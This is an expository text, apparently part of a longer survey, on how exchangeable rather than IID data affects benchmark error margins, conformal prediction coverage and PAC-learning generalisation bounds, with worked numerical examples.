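Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic model on 1,000 of its patients and finds an error rate of 8%. If these patients and the hospital's future patients form an infinitely exchangeable sequence, we can be at least 98.6% confident that the long-run error rate at this hospital is between 3% and 13%. Other hospitals may have different equipment and patients, which makes them different components. Testing another 10,000 patients here would narrow the interval for this hospital but reveal almost nothing about the average error rate across hospitals.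 Estimating that average requires data from many hospitals, and the precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of hospitals sampled.

Lin and colleagues measured how much the choice of population matters for MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. They tested six open-weight language models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters. The accuracy of the best model, Qwen3 8B, averaged 76.4% over the subjects but ranged from 45% to 94%.

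If the population is the benchmark itself, the score of a model that has answered every question has no sampling error. Sampling error arises only when someone tests the model on a random subset of the questions to save money. The table compares the margin that Lin and colleagues guarantee with 95% probability to the margin that 95% of random subsets stayed within for the worst of the six models.

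| Questions asked | Guaranteed margin | Actual margin, worst model |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 8.5 points | 6.2 points |
| 1,000 | 4.1 points | 3.0 points |
| 5,000 | 1.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.7 points | 0.5 points |

The proof assumes infinite exchangeability. The component mean then contributes equally to the subset's average and to the full average, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. But the assumption is hardly needed here. Serfling's inequality requires only that the subset be chosen at random, and it gives the same 4.1 points for 1,000 questions, however the questions were written.

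The margins are much wider if the population includes subjects that MMLU could have covered but didn't. The usual calculation, which treats all 14,042 answers as independent, gives Qwen3 8B a margin of 0.7 points. Lin and colleagues instead treat the subjects within each of four broad domains as exchangeable draws from a larger set, which gives a margin of 4.7 points. Across the six models, the usual margins are 0.7 to 0.8 points and the wider ones are 3.3 to 5.3 points. With subjects treated as draws, precision depends mainly on the number of subjects, which is 57. Qwen3 8B's accuracies have a standard deviation of about 12 points across subjects, so their average has a standard error of about $12/\sqrt{57}=1.6$ points. Adding questions to each subject would barely reduce that error.

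The margins differ partly because they use different multipliers. The usual margin is 1.96 standard errors, from the normal approximation, whereas the wider one uses a more conservative Hoeffding-type multiplier of 2.72. If both used 1.96, Qwen3 8B's wider margin would be about 3.4 points, still almost five times the usual one.

The wider margin also depends on the assumption that the 57 subjects in MMLU are exchangeable with the ones it left out, which cannot be confirmed from the scores. When Lin and colleagues split each subject's questions randomly in half, the subjects that were easy for a model in one half tended to be easy in the other, with average correlations between 0.66 and 0.95 within domains. This is good evidence that the differences between subjects are real, but it does not establish exchangeability, because nobody drew the 57 subjects at random from a list of all subjects.

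## Does coverage hold for the calibration set actually drawn?

For IID data, split conformal prediction comes close to its target coverage with almost every large calibration set. For exchangeable data with a 90% target, coverage can be zero for one calibration set in ten, however large the sets are. Failures this severe can occur only if the data might end soon after calibration. If the sequence could continue forever and stay exchangeable, large shortfalls are as rare as for IID data.

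These statements concern training-conditional coverage, which holds the calibration set fixed. Marginal coverage is its average over calibration sets.

### The Beta law for IID data

We treat the trained model as fixed, so the scores are IID. Let $F(s)$ be the probability that a score is at most $s$, and suppose $F$ is continuous, which rules out ties. The prediction set contains the true answer if the new score is at most the threshold $S_{(k)}$, the $k$-th smallest of the $n$ calibration scores. Since the new score is independent of the calibration set, the training-conditional coverage is $F(S_{(k)})$.

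To find its distribution, replace each score $S_i$ by $U_i=F(S_i)$. These new numbers are IID and uniform between 0 and 1, and they have the same order as the scores. The coverage is therefore the $k$-th smallest of $n$ uniform numbers. It is at most $x$ exactly when at least $k$ of the numbers are at most $x$, so

$$P\big(F(S_{(k)})\le x\big)=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom nj x^j(1-x)^{n-j}.$$

This formula defines the Beta$(k,\,n+1-k)$ distribution. If $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ is a whole number, it equals $k$, and the coverage follows the Beta$\big((1-\alpha)(n+1),\,\alpha(n+1)\big)$ distribution, with mean $1-\alpha$ and variance $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$. This distribution doesn't depend on the model or $F$, so a better model makes the intervals narrower but doesn't make their coverage vary less between calibration sets.

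The table gives the spread for a 90% target.

| Calibration points | Standard deviation of coverage | Coverage for the middle 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 6.5 points | 77.4% to 98.1% |
| 99 | 3.0 points | 84.7% to 94.4% |
| 999 | 0.95 points | 88.4% to 91.5% |

With 19 calibration houses, 42% of calibration sets give less than 90% coverage for house prices, and 8% give less than 80%. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) tabulates how many calibration examples are needed for coverage to be close to 90% with 95% probability. Coverage within 5 percentage points of 90% requires 128 examples, within 1 percentage point requires 3,448, and within half a percentage point requires 13,821.

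Angelopoulos and colleagues show that ties can only help, in the sense that low coverage is never more likely than under the Beta law. They also give a simpler bound, similar to Hoeffding's inequality:

$$P\big(\text{coverage}\le 1-\alpha-\Delta\big)\ \le\ e^{-2n\Delta^2}.$$

With 999 points and a 90% target, at most 0.68% of calibration sets have coverage of 85% or less.

### A stricter nominal level

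Suppose we want coverage of at least 90% for at least 95% of calibration sets. With 999 calibration points, the usual threshold is the 900th smallest score, and just under half of calibration sets then give coverage below 90%. By the Beta law, raising the nominal level to 91.5%, which makes the threshold the 915th smallest score, lowers this share to just under 5%.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives both an exact criterion of this kind and a simpler recipe. If a share $\delta$ of calibration sets may fall short of the target coverage, the recipe subtracts $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ from $\alpha$. In the example, this lowers the nominal error rate from 10% to 6.1% and selects the 939th smallest score, so the intervals are wider than necessary.

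This guarantee requires at least 29 calibration scores if the threshold is to be finite. Even a threshold set at the largest of $n$ scores has coverage below 90% with probability $0.9^n$, which first drops below 5% at $n=29$. Vovk points out that such results follow from the classical theory of tolerance regions, to which Samuel Wilks and Abraham Wald contributed in the early 1940s.

### When the calibration set reveals the next score

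The derivation of the Beta law assumed that the new score is independent of the calibration scores, which exchangeability doesn't guarantee. Suppose 20 scores are a random ordering of the numbers 1 to 20. The first 19 are the calibration scores and the last belongs to the new point. The scores are exchangeable, but the calibration scores determine the new score because it is the missing number.

With a 90% target, the threshold is the 18th smallest calibration score. If the missing number is 18 or less, the threshold is 19, and the prediction set contains the true answer. If the missing number is 19 or 20, the threshold is 18, and the prediction set does not contain the true answer. Each of the 20 numbers is equally likely to be missing, so the training-conditional coverage is 1 for 90% of calibration sets and 0 for the other 10%. The average is 90%, as guaranteed, but no calibration set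 has coverage near 90%.

Collecting more calibration data does not help. If 999 calibration scores and one new score are a random ordering of 1 to 1,000, a nominal level of 90% still gives zero coverage for 10% of calibration sets. Raising the nominal level helps less than it does under IID, because the share of failing sets equals the nominal error rate. Reducing the share of sets with coverage below 90% to 5% takes a nominal level of 95%, compared with 91.5% for IID data.

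No exchangeable distribution does worse than this. Let $M(D)$ be the probability of a miss given the calibration set $D$. Its average is at most $\alpha$, so by Markov's inequality

$$P\big(M(D)\ge a\big)\ \le\ \frac{\alpha}{a}.$$

With a 90% coverage target, a miss can be certain for at most 10% of calibration sets, and the random ordering reaches this limit. The probability of a miss can be 20% or more for at most half of calibration sets.

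Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that exchangeability alone cannot guarantee training-conditional coverage, because the quantiles of the calibration scores need not concentrate around those of any true distribution. But the counterexample is unusual because the exact contents of the bag are known in advance and the data end one observation after calibration.

### If the data continue

The failure becomes milder if the data stay exchangeable for longer. Suppose $m$ new points follow the $n$ calibration points, and there are no ties. Marques shows that the number of correct predictions among these $m$ has the same distribution for all exchangeable data. We would get this distribution by drawing a coverage level from the Beta law and counting the successes in $m$ independent trials with that probability of success. With one new point, the prediction has a 90% chance of being correct, as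 in the random ordering.

The result concerns the share of correct predictions among the $m$ points, but it also limits how much training-conditional coverage can vary. Given the calibration set, each of the $m$ points has the same chance of a correct prediction, by exchangeability. That chance is therefore the expected share of correct predictions given the calibration set. Taking such a conditional expectation never increases the variance, so

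$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{coverage given }D)\ \le\ \alpha(1-\alpha)\,\frac{n+1+m}{m\,(n+2)}.$$

A random ordering of the numbers 1 to $n+m$ attains this bound. The calibration set then determines which numbers are left, though not their order, and therefore the exact share of correct predictions. The table shows this worst case for 999 calibration points and a 90% target.

| New points | Largest possible standard deviation of coverage |
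|---|---|
| 1 | 30 points |
| 10 | 9.5 points |
| 100 | 3.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points |
| No end | 0.95 points |

If the data can continue for about as long as the calibration set itself, the worst case is already close to IID.

### Not knowing the component

Within each component of an infinitely exchangeable sequence, the scores are IID, so the coverage $L$, given the calibration set and the component, follows the Beta law. If the threshold stays fixed, $L$ is also the long-run share of correct predictions. This law is the same in every component, so $L$ also follows it overall, as Marques proves.

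Papers state the law for slightly different quantities. Angelopoulos and colleagues state it for coverage given the training data when the data are IID, while *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) introduces it for coverage given the calibration set when the data are exchangeable. Coverage given the calibration set equals $L$ for IID data, because there is only one component, but the two can differ for other exchangeable data.

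Suppose a clinic has one of two types of scanner but doesn't know which. With the threshold it has computed, coverage would be 95% for one type and 80% for the other. If the calibration scores leave both types equally probable, training-conditional coverage is 87.5%, but the long-run share of correct predictions will be either 95% or 80%.

A clinic that doesn't know its component can still use the Beta law. With 999 calibration points, the long-run coverage $L$ is 85% or less with probability at most 0.68%. This probability is an average over calibration sets, and it could be higher given some sets than others. By Markov's inequality, it is 10% or more for at most 6.8% of calibration sets.

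This is weaker than the IID statement, in which a known calibration set and a known distribution would settle $L$ completely. But for training-conditional coverage itself, nothing is lost in the simpler bound. Write $c(D)$ for the average of $L$ given the calibration set, which is the training-conditional coverage. For every $\lambda>0$, Jensen's inequality gives

$$e^{-\lambda c(D)}\ \le\ E\big[e^{-\lambda L}\mid D\big],\qquad\text{so}\qquad E\big[e^{-\lambda c(D)}\big]\ \le\ E\big[e^{-\lambda L}\big].$$

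The bound $e^{-2n\Delta^2}$ comes from applying Markov's inequality to an exponential of this kind, so it also holds for $c(D)$. Training-conditional coverage is therefore 85% or less for at most 0.68% of calibration sets, as for IID data. The impossibility result for exchangeable data thus concerns sequences that may be short. The guarantee assumes that the new points come from the same component as the calibration set, so it does not apply to a clinic that replaces its scanner after calibration.

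### Full conformal prediction can fail even for IID data

Full conformal prediction, which includes the new point in the training data, has the same marginal guarantee as the split method. However, Bian and Barber (2022) prove in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* that the full method's training-conditional coverage can fall far below the target level, even when the data are IID.

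The proof uses a contrived learning algorithm. Each input determines a number of steps around a clock with many positions, with all numbers equally likely. To predict the answer for a point in the data, the algorithm adds up the steps of all the other points and moves the clock's hand by the total. If the hand stops in the first tenth of the clock, the algorithm predicts a value far larger than almost any real answer. Otherwise it predicts zero.

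For the new point, the other points are exactly the training points, so the training set alone determines where the hand stops. For about 10% of training sets, it stops in the first tenth, and the prediction is then absurd for every new input. For a training point, the total leaves out that point's own steps, so the hand stops at a different place for each one. About 90% of these points get the prediction zero, with errors of ordinary size. The threshold is therefore also of ordinary size, so the prediction set is a moderate interval around an absurd value and almost never contains the true value.

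For any data distribution in which no single input value has positive probability, there is an algorithm whose coverage is close to zero on some training sets. With a million training points and a 90% target, the theorem implies that at least 7.8% of training sets have coverage of at most one in a trillion. The marginal guarantee still holds because the algorithm ignores the order of the data. Coverage is near 100% on the other roughly 90% of training sets, which raises the average to the target.

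Split conformal prediction avoids the problem because its scores are IID once the model is fixed, so their quantiles converge as the calibration set grows. In full conformal prediction, every score depends on every data point. The jackknife+ can fail in the same way. It trains $n$ models, each leaving out one training point, and combines their predictions with the errors on the points left out. CV+ is safer because it divides the data into a fixed number of groups and leaves out a whole group at a time. Bian and Barber prove that its miss rate is at most about $2\alpha$ for most training sets if each group is large.

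Nobody would use the clock algorithm, so Bian and Barber also simulated ridge regression, a standard linear method, with almost no regularisation. They used 500 training points, a 90% coverage target and 200 trials for each number of input variables. With 125, 250 or 1,000 variables, the miss rate of full conformal prediction stayed near 10%. With 500 variables, it varied widely and was well above 10% in a large fraction of the trials. A linear model with about as many variables as data points is extremely sensitive to individual points, much like the clock algorithm. The split method trained its model on only 250 points, so that model was most sensitive with 250 variables, but the miss rate still stayed near 10%.

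### Stable algorithms restore the guarantee

These simulations suggested that full conformal prediction is reliable when the fitted model does not depend too much on a few data points. Liang and Barber (2023), in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*, prove this for IID data. They measure stability by $\beta$, the average change in the prediction for a training point when the algorithm receives about $m$ additional points. They also widen the prediction set slightly, by adding a margin $\gamma$ to the threshold. The miss rate given the training set is then less than

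$$\alpha+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\min(n,m)}}+2\sqrt[3]{\frac{2\beta}{\gamma}}$$

with probability at least $1-3\delta-\sqrt[3]{2\beta/\gamma}$.

The proof adds $m$ hypothetical test points to the $n$ training points. The number $m$ must be large so that the share of misses among the test points is close to the miss rate for this training set, since a single test point gives almost no information about that rate. Exchangeability controls the share of misses for a model trained on all $n+m$ points, and stability ensures that the actual model makes similar predictions.

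Even with a perfectly stable algorithm, $n=m=10{,}000$ and $\delta=1\%$, the theorem only bounds the miss rate at 14.6% for a 10% target. Keeping the cube-root term at 0.01 for house prices with a margin of $1,000 requires the average prediction to change by no more than a twentieth of a cent when the training set roughly doubles. The theorem explains why full conformal prediction usually works, but it rarely gives a useful guarantee for a particular model.

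The stability assumption is also hard to check. Ridge regression with enough regularisation is stable by design, as is bagging, which averages models trained on random subsamples. Most modern algorithms are too complex to analyse for stability. Liang and Barber cite a proof by Kim and Barber that testing cannot replace this analysis, because any test that certifies stability without other assumptions has little more power than random guessing.

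*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces IID in this argument with finite exchangeability. It learns rules for stopping AI agent runs that are likely to fail, and uses the same past runs to learn the rules and set their thresholds. The proof assumes that the runs in each class, successful or failing, belong to a longer exchangeable sequence with $m$ further runs. The result depends on $m$, as in the table above. Suppose a class has 1,000 past runs, 10% of them are allowed to exceed the threshold, and the rules are perfectly stable. With $m=1{,}000$, the next run exceeds the threshold with probability at most 16.3%, for 95% of training sets. With $m=1$, the bound is the trivial 100%.

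### Models that keep training

Split conformal prediction sets data aside and full conformal prediction needs many model fits, so neither suits a model that learns continuously from a stream of data. *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (Cheng, Liang and Barber, September 2026) introduced a method for this case. Each new observation first serves as a calibration point for the current model and then becomes training data. The method compares a candidate answer for the next point with each past observation, scoring both with the model as it was just before that observation arrived. It keeps the candidate if the candidate's score is higher in fewer than $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ of the $n$ comparisons.

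Each comparison is fair because its model was trained without either point. But different comparisons use different models, so the usual rank argument doesn't apply. Cheng and colleagues prove that marginal coverage is at least $1-2\alpha$ for exchangeable data and any training process. With a 90% target, this guarantees only 80%. The factor of two can't be removed without further assumptions, because some sequences of score functions bring coverage arbitrarily close to $1-2\alpha$ even for IID data.

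Their training-conditional guarantee does assume IID. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the stream, the miss rate for the next point is at most

$$2\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha^2(n+1)}}.$$

For a 90% target and $\delta=5\%$, this is 44.5% after 10,000 observations and 22.4% after a million. Another version gives 27.8% after a million observations, but it holds at all times simultaneously, so it remains valid if someone uses the results to decide when to stop training. Since the theorem covers every IID distribution, it also applies within each component of an infinitely exchangeable sequence.

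If the models eventually rank most pairs of points the same way, coverage for IID data approaches $1-\alpha$ instead of $1-2\alpha$. Cheng and colleagues tested the method on linear regression with 200 input variables, using 100 streams of 40,000 observations each. Each stream passed through the unstable stage when it had about as many observations as variables. By the end, average coverage was still very close to the target at every level they tried.

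## Can a model learned from exchangeable data be guaranteed to generalise?

Learning theory can guarantee that a model learned from exchangeable data will do well on later observations in the same sequence, if the sequence is long enough. It can't guarantee a low error rate over the whole population of possible inputs, because a single exchangeable sequence may never include most of that population.

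### PAC learning and the VC bound

Suppose a learner picks a yes/no rule from a fixed class, such as all upright rectangles in the plane, where the answer is yes inside the rectangle and no outside. Suppose also that one rule in the class, $f$, labels every input correctly. The learner sees $n$ labelled examples and returns a rule $\hat f$. With IID inputs from a distribution $Q$, the error rate of $\hat f$ is the probability that it mislabels a new input from $Q$. The learner is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) if, for every $Q$ and every $f$ in the class,

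$$P\big(\text{error rate of }\hat f\le\varepsilon\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

once $n$ is large enough. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error we tolerate and $\delta$ is the chance of an unlucky training set. Dughmi (2025), in *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)*, also describes the version for classes in which no rule is always right. The learner then only has to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best rule in the class.

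The number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. It is 4 for rectangles in the plane. If $d$ is finite, it is enough to return any rule that fits all the training examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rate of such a rule is at most of the order of

$$\frac dn\ln\frac nd+\frac1n\ln\frac1\delta,$$

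a standard bound that Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022), in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal*, trace to Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. The bound holds for every $Q$, but it assumes IID data.

### A sequence that repeats one point

A sequence that repeats one number forever, with that number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, is exchangeable because reordering identical values changes nothing. *Predictive PAC learnability* (Pestov, 2010) uses such sequences to show that no class with more than one rule is PAC learnable from exchangeable data in general.

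For example, suppose each rule in the class calls a number "high" if it is above some cutoff and "low" otherwise. This class has VC dimension 1, so it is about as easy to learn as a class can be. If the repeated number is 0.3 and its label is "low", the cutoff could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1. Guessing the middle, 0.65, could mislabel up to 35% of the numbers between 0 and 1. More copies of 0.3 will not narrow the range of possible cutoffs, but the guess will label every future observation correctly because each one will also be 0.3.

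### Where the proof uses independence

The usual proof of the VC bound uses a hypothetical second sample of $n$ examples, drawn after the training sample. It compares the error rates on the two samples and then replaces the second sample's error rate with the true error rate, which is the only step that requires independence.

If $2n$ labelled examples are exchangeable, then given the examples but not their order, every split into a training half and a second half is equally likely. A fixed rule that mislabels $m$ of the $2n$ examples fits the training half perfectly only if all $m$ land in the second half. The first lands there with probability $1/2$, and each further one does so with a slightly lower probability if the earlier ones did, because fewer places are left. The chance that the rule fits the training half perfectly is therefore at most $2^{-m}$.

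The class may contain infinitely many rules, but on these $2n$ points they produce at most $(2en/d)^d$ different labellings. Adding up the chances for all of them gives

$$P\big(\text{some rule fits the training half and makes at least }k\text{ mistakes in the other}\big)\ \le\ \Big(\frac{2en}{d}\Big)^{d}\,2^{-k}.$$

With $d=10$ and $n=1{,}000$, there are at most about $2\times10^{27}$ labellings, and the bound for $k=98$ is 0.7%. So, with probability at least 99%, a rule that fits 1,000 examples makes at most 97 mistakes on the next 1,000. This holds for any exchangeable data, including the sequence that repeats one number forever.

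For the replacement, suppose a rule that fits the training data has a true error rate above $\varepsilon$. If the second sample is independent of the first, this rule will make at least $\varepsilon n/2$ mistakes on it with probability at least one half, provided $\varepsilon n$ is at least 8. Bad rules would therefore be visible in the second sample at least half the time, so

$$P\big(\text{some rule fits the training data and has error rate above }\varepsilon\big)\ \le\ 2\Big(\frac{2en}{d}\Big)^{d}\,2^{-\varepsilon n/2}.$$

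For the same $d$ and $n$, the error rate is at most 20% with probability above 99%. This step fails when the same number is repeated, because the guess of 0.65 may have an error rate of 35% over all numbers but makes no mistakes on the second sample, which is just more copies of 0.3.

Recent proofs still use this comparison. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026), for instance, fixes the unordered sample, treats the order as a random shuffle and applies a bound for draws without replacement. It shows that every rule's error rate on the first part of a sample is, up to a small margin, between half and twice its rate on the whole sample.

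Srinivas (2025), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*, gives a version for an exchangeable sequence of $T$ observations. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of yes answers among the first $t$ observations is within $\varepsilon$ of the share among all $T$, for every rule in the class at once, if

$$t\ \ge\ C\,\frac{d\ln(d/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

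for some constant $C$. The proof quotes Hoeffding's inequality with the overall expected value as the target, which fails for exchangeable data such as tosses of the unidentified coin. But the argument works if the target is the finite-population mean, here the average of all $T$ values.

Srinivas uses the result to choose prediction intervals. At each step, the algorithm picks the shortest interval that covered enough of the past observations. Selecting an interval for its past coverage could make that coverage misleading, but intervals have VC dimension 2, so past coverage is close to coverage over the whole sequence for every interval simultaneously. The algorithm's expected coverage falls short of the target by at most $O(\sqrt{\ln T/T})$. With probability at least 99%, its intervals are never longer than the best fixed interval chosen in hindsight, apart from a minimum width set in advance.

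### Changing the target

Pestov's remedy is to ask only about the next observation, given the data so far. A learner is *predictively PAC* if

$$P\Big(P\big(\hat f(X_{n+1})\ne f(X_{n+1})\,\big|\,X_1,\dots,X_n\big)>\varepsilon\Big)<\delta .$$

For IID data, this definition is the same as the ordinary one. In the repeated-number example, the inner probability is zero after one observation, even though the learner never finds the cutoff. Pestov accepts that in general one can learn only the function's future values, not the function itself.

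Pestov proves that every class with finite VC dimension is predictively PAC learnable from infinitely exchangeable data. By de Finetti's theorem, the data are IID given the mixture component that produced them, so for nearly all training sets the learned rule has a low error rate on that component. But the training data may be consistent with several components, and the rule may have a high error rate on some of them. Markov's inequality limits how often these bad components keep a substantial probability given the training data. This argument requires the IID guarantee to hold with $\varepsilon/2$ in place of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta\varepsilon$ in place of $\delta$.

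He compares explicit sample sizes. A standard, rather loose formula for IID data is

$$n=\max\left\{\frac{8d}{\varepsilon}\log_2\frac{8e}{\varepsilon},\ \frac4\varepsilon\log_2\frac2\delta\right\}.$$

For $d=10$, $\varepsilon=10\%$ and $\delta=5\%$, this gives about 6,200 examples, and the version for exchangeable data gives about 14,000. Most of the increase comes from halving $\varepsilon$. Pestov did this for simplicity, and a more careful proof can largely avoid it. The stricter $\delta$ adds few examples because it appears only inside a logarithm.

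Pestov asked whether the original sample size would still suffice. Shalizi and Kontorovich (2013), in *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*, showed that it does if the target is the error rate on the component that produced the data. Their proof averages the IID bound over the components, as in the earlier argument about tests. The same argument covers mixtures of time-dependent processes if each process has its own bound.

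They also object to Pestov's target because it changes with every new observation and averages over components that the learner will never encounter. In their view, the target should concern the long-run future of the sequence that supplied the training data. This seems right for a model in long-term use, but Pestov's target is more natural for a single decision about the next case when the component is unknown.

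Papers on IID data sometimes say that their results extend to exchangeable data by de Finetti's theorem. *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Jung, Noarov and colleagues, 2022) makes this claim for a method that guarantees coverage within each of many overlapping groups. The claim is correct if "the underlying distribution" in the paper's theorem means the IID component of the mixture from which the data were drawn, and if the sequence could be extended indefinitely while remaining exchangeable.

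### A fixed collection, split at random

Vapnik proposed *transductive* learning, in which we have a fixed collection of inputs and no population. We are given the labels of a randomly chosen part of the collection and have to predict the rest. Tang and Liu (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Transductive Learning and its Applications*, stress that all the randomness comes from the split, so the data need not satisfy any assumption. In their example, each node in a network has a label, and linked nodes influence each other. The labels may be strongly dependent, but choosing at random which ones to reveal puts the nodes in random order.

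The comparison of two halves in the VC proof is a transductive bound. *PAC-Bayesian Inductive and Transductive Learning* (Catoni, 2006) generalises it by allowing the second sample to be $k$ times as large as the training sample and by replacing the count of labellings with a prior, which is a probability distribution over rules. A rule with prior weight $w$ incurs a penalty of $\ln(1/w)$. Bounds of this type are called PAC-Bayesian. In Catoni's version, the prior may depend on the entire collection, but not on which points are in the training sample. Spreading the weight evenly over the possible labellings of the collection recovers the VC count.

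The proof needs even less than exchangeability. Suppose the $n$ training points form a column, with $k$ further points beside each, giving $n$ rows of $k+1$ points. Catoni assumes only that rotating the points within any row leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Because the rows rotate separately, a rule's mistakes in the training column are independent given what each row contains. The expected value of the exponential therefore splits into a product, as in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality, even though the observations may depend on each other.

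Let $r_1$ be a rule's error rate on the training sample and $r_2$ its error rate on the second sample. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule in the class satisfies

$$r_2\ \le\ \frac{k+1}{k}\cdot\frac{1-e^{-br_1-c}}{1-e^{-b}}-\frac{r_1}{k},\qquad c=\frac{d\ln\frac{e(k+1)n}{d}+\ln\frac1\delta}{n},$$

for all $b>0$, so we can use the $b$ that gives the lowest bound. Catoni works out an example with 1,000 training points, VC dimension 10, a training error rate of 20% and $\delta=1\%$:

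| What the bound limits | Assumption | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on 1,000 further points | Each training point can swap with its partner | 50.3% |
| Error rate on 1,000 further points | Exchangeable | 44.5% |
| Error rate on about 16,000 further points | Each row can rotate | 40.9% |
| Expected error rate | Independent | 42.7% |

The bounds in the table come from slightly different refinements of the method. A larger second sample tightens the bound because its error rate fluctuates less, although there are more labellings to allow for. Extending the bound from such a sample's error rate to the expected error rate requires independence but raises it by less than 2 points. All four bounds are far above the training error, and the one in the first row is higher than the error rate of guessing.

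Tang and Liu's bound depends on how much information the learned model carries about which labels were revealed in training, measured by mutual information, rather than on the number of rules. With 1,000 revealed and 1,000 hidden labels, a model that carries 10 nats (about 14 bits) of this information has an expected gap between training and test error of at most 10 percentage points. A model that memorises its labels carries far more, which makes the bound useless.

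### When only one more observation follows

Comparing two samples guarantees little if the second is very small. Suppose 1,000 cards have different numbers and none is marked. A learner chooses from the rules that mark at most one card, a class with VC dimension 1. After seeing 999 of the shuffled cards, it could return the rule "only the missing card is marked", which fits all the training data but is certain to be wrong about the last card. With IID draws, the error rate of a rule that wrongly marks one card is the probability of drawing that card.

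With finitely exchangeable data, fitting the training set does not guarantee generalisation, so the choice among the rules that fit it matters. In Dughmi's example, someone labels $n$ points in the plane yes or no by whether they lie in some rectangle, hides one label at random and asks us to predict it. An arbitrary rectangle that fits the other labels may be wrong every time. The *smallest* rectangle around the visible yes points is wrong with probability at most $4/n$, because hiding a label changes this rectangle only if the point is one of the four that fix its sides, and the prediction is correct whenever the rectangle stays the same.

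This is a leave-one-out argument. We count how many of the $n+1$ points, training points and new point together, would be mispredicted by a model trained on the other $n$. If the data are exchangeable, each point is equally likely to be the new one, so the expected error is the expected count divided by $n+1$. *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability* (2022) states for IID data that drawing $n$ examples and then one more is the same as drawing $n+1$ and setting aside a random one. Exchangeability alone is enough for this, as it was for the rank argument behind conformal prediction.

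#### The one-inclusion graph

David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth found a method that achieves this for every class of finite VC dimension. It uses the $n$ training inputs and the new input together:

1. List all the labellings that the class can give these $n+1$ points, and connect two labellings with a line if they differ at exactly one point. This is the *one-inclusion graph*.
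2. Give every line a direction, so that at most $d$ lines point away from any labelling. The directions must not depend on which point is new.
3. If the training labels leave only one possible label for the new point, predict that label. Otherwise exactly two labellings fit, and a line connects them. Predict according to the one it points to.

Step 2 is always possible because the graph, and every part of it, has at most $d$ times as many lines as labellings. *When are epsilon-nets small?* (2017) sketches the argument.

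Now consider the correct labelling. Leaving out a point leads to a mistake only if the line for that point leads away from the correct labelling. At most $d$ lines do, so at most $d$ of the $n+1$ points cause mistakes, and

$$\text{expected error}\ \le\ \frac{d}{n+1}.$$

With $d=10$ and $n=999$, this is 1%. For the cards, the graph is a star. The labelling "no card is marked" is at the centre, and a line joins it to each labelling with a single marked card. If all lines point to the centre, the method predicts "unmarked" whenever both answers are possible. It is wrong only if there is a marked card and it comes last.

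#### Support vectors

A similar count works for support vector machines, the classifiers behind the first form of conformal prediction. As *Span error bound for weighted SVM with applications in hyperparameter selection* (2018) explains, the classifier labels every training point that is not a support vector correctly, and removing such a point leaves the boundary unchanged. Only support vectors can therefore cause leave-one-out mistakes, so

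$$\text{expected error}\ \le\ \frac{E[\text{number of support vectors among } n+1\text{ points}]}{n+1}.$$

With an average of 80 support vectors among 800 examples, the bound is 10%. It doesn't involve the VC dimension, so it can be small even when the class of possible boundaries is very rich. But the expected number of support vectors is usually unknown, and the number in a single fit is only an estimate of it.

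### From expected error to high probability

Leave-one-out bounds average over training sets, as marginal coverage does. Markov's inequality turns them into a statement about most training sets, but a weak one: the error rate given the training set is at most

$$\frac{d}{(n+1)\,\delta}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $d=10$ and $n=999$, an expected error of 1% thus becomes an error rate of at most 20% for 95% of training sets.

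When an exchangeable sequence contains only the training data and one further observation, a few training sets can account for all the error, just as a few calibration sets can account for all the misses of split conformal prediction.

This can happen with IID data too. Warmuth conjectured in 2004 that the one-inclusion graph method always achieves the best possible high-probability bound for IID data, which is of the order of $\frac dn+\frac1n\ln\frac1\delta$. Aden-Ali and colleagues refuted the conjecture. Their idea also works with 1,000 unmarked cards, numbered from 1 to 1,000, when the training set consists of 500 different cards. The method adds up the numbers on the training cards and divides by 1,001. If the remainder has one particular value, the method predicts that every unseen card is marked. Otherwise it predicts that none is.

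Among any 501 cards, there is at most one whose removal leaves a sum with the chosen remainder. So at most one in 501 leave-one-out predictions is wrong, as the method requires for $d=1$. But some remainder occurs for at least one in 1,001 training sets. If we choose that remainder, the method is wrong about every unseen card for all of these training sets, an error rate of 50% over the 1,000 cards. The trick resembles the clock algorithm that spoils full conformal prediction. In the general construction, which allows repeated draws, the error rate is at least of the order of $d/(n\delta)$ with probability at least $\delta$, so Markov's inequality gives essentially the best possible bound. The construction applies to many common classes, including intervals on a line and half-planes.

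This result concerns badly chosen directions in the graph. For rectangles and similar classes, good directions achieve the optimal bound for IID data. For other classes, one can combine several predictors. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth split the sample into about $\ln(1/\delta)$ parts, learned a rule from each and picked the best, which gives an error rate of the order of $\frac dn\ln\frac1\delta$. *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (2023) instead trains the method on the first quarter of the data, retrains it with one more example at a time until it has used nearly the full sample, and combines the resulting predictors by vote. This also gives a high-probability bound. Both methods assume IID data, so for an exchangeable sequence they bound the error rate on the IID component it was drawn from, and only if the sequence could be extended indefinitely.

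## Where do real data break the two assumptions?

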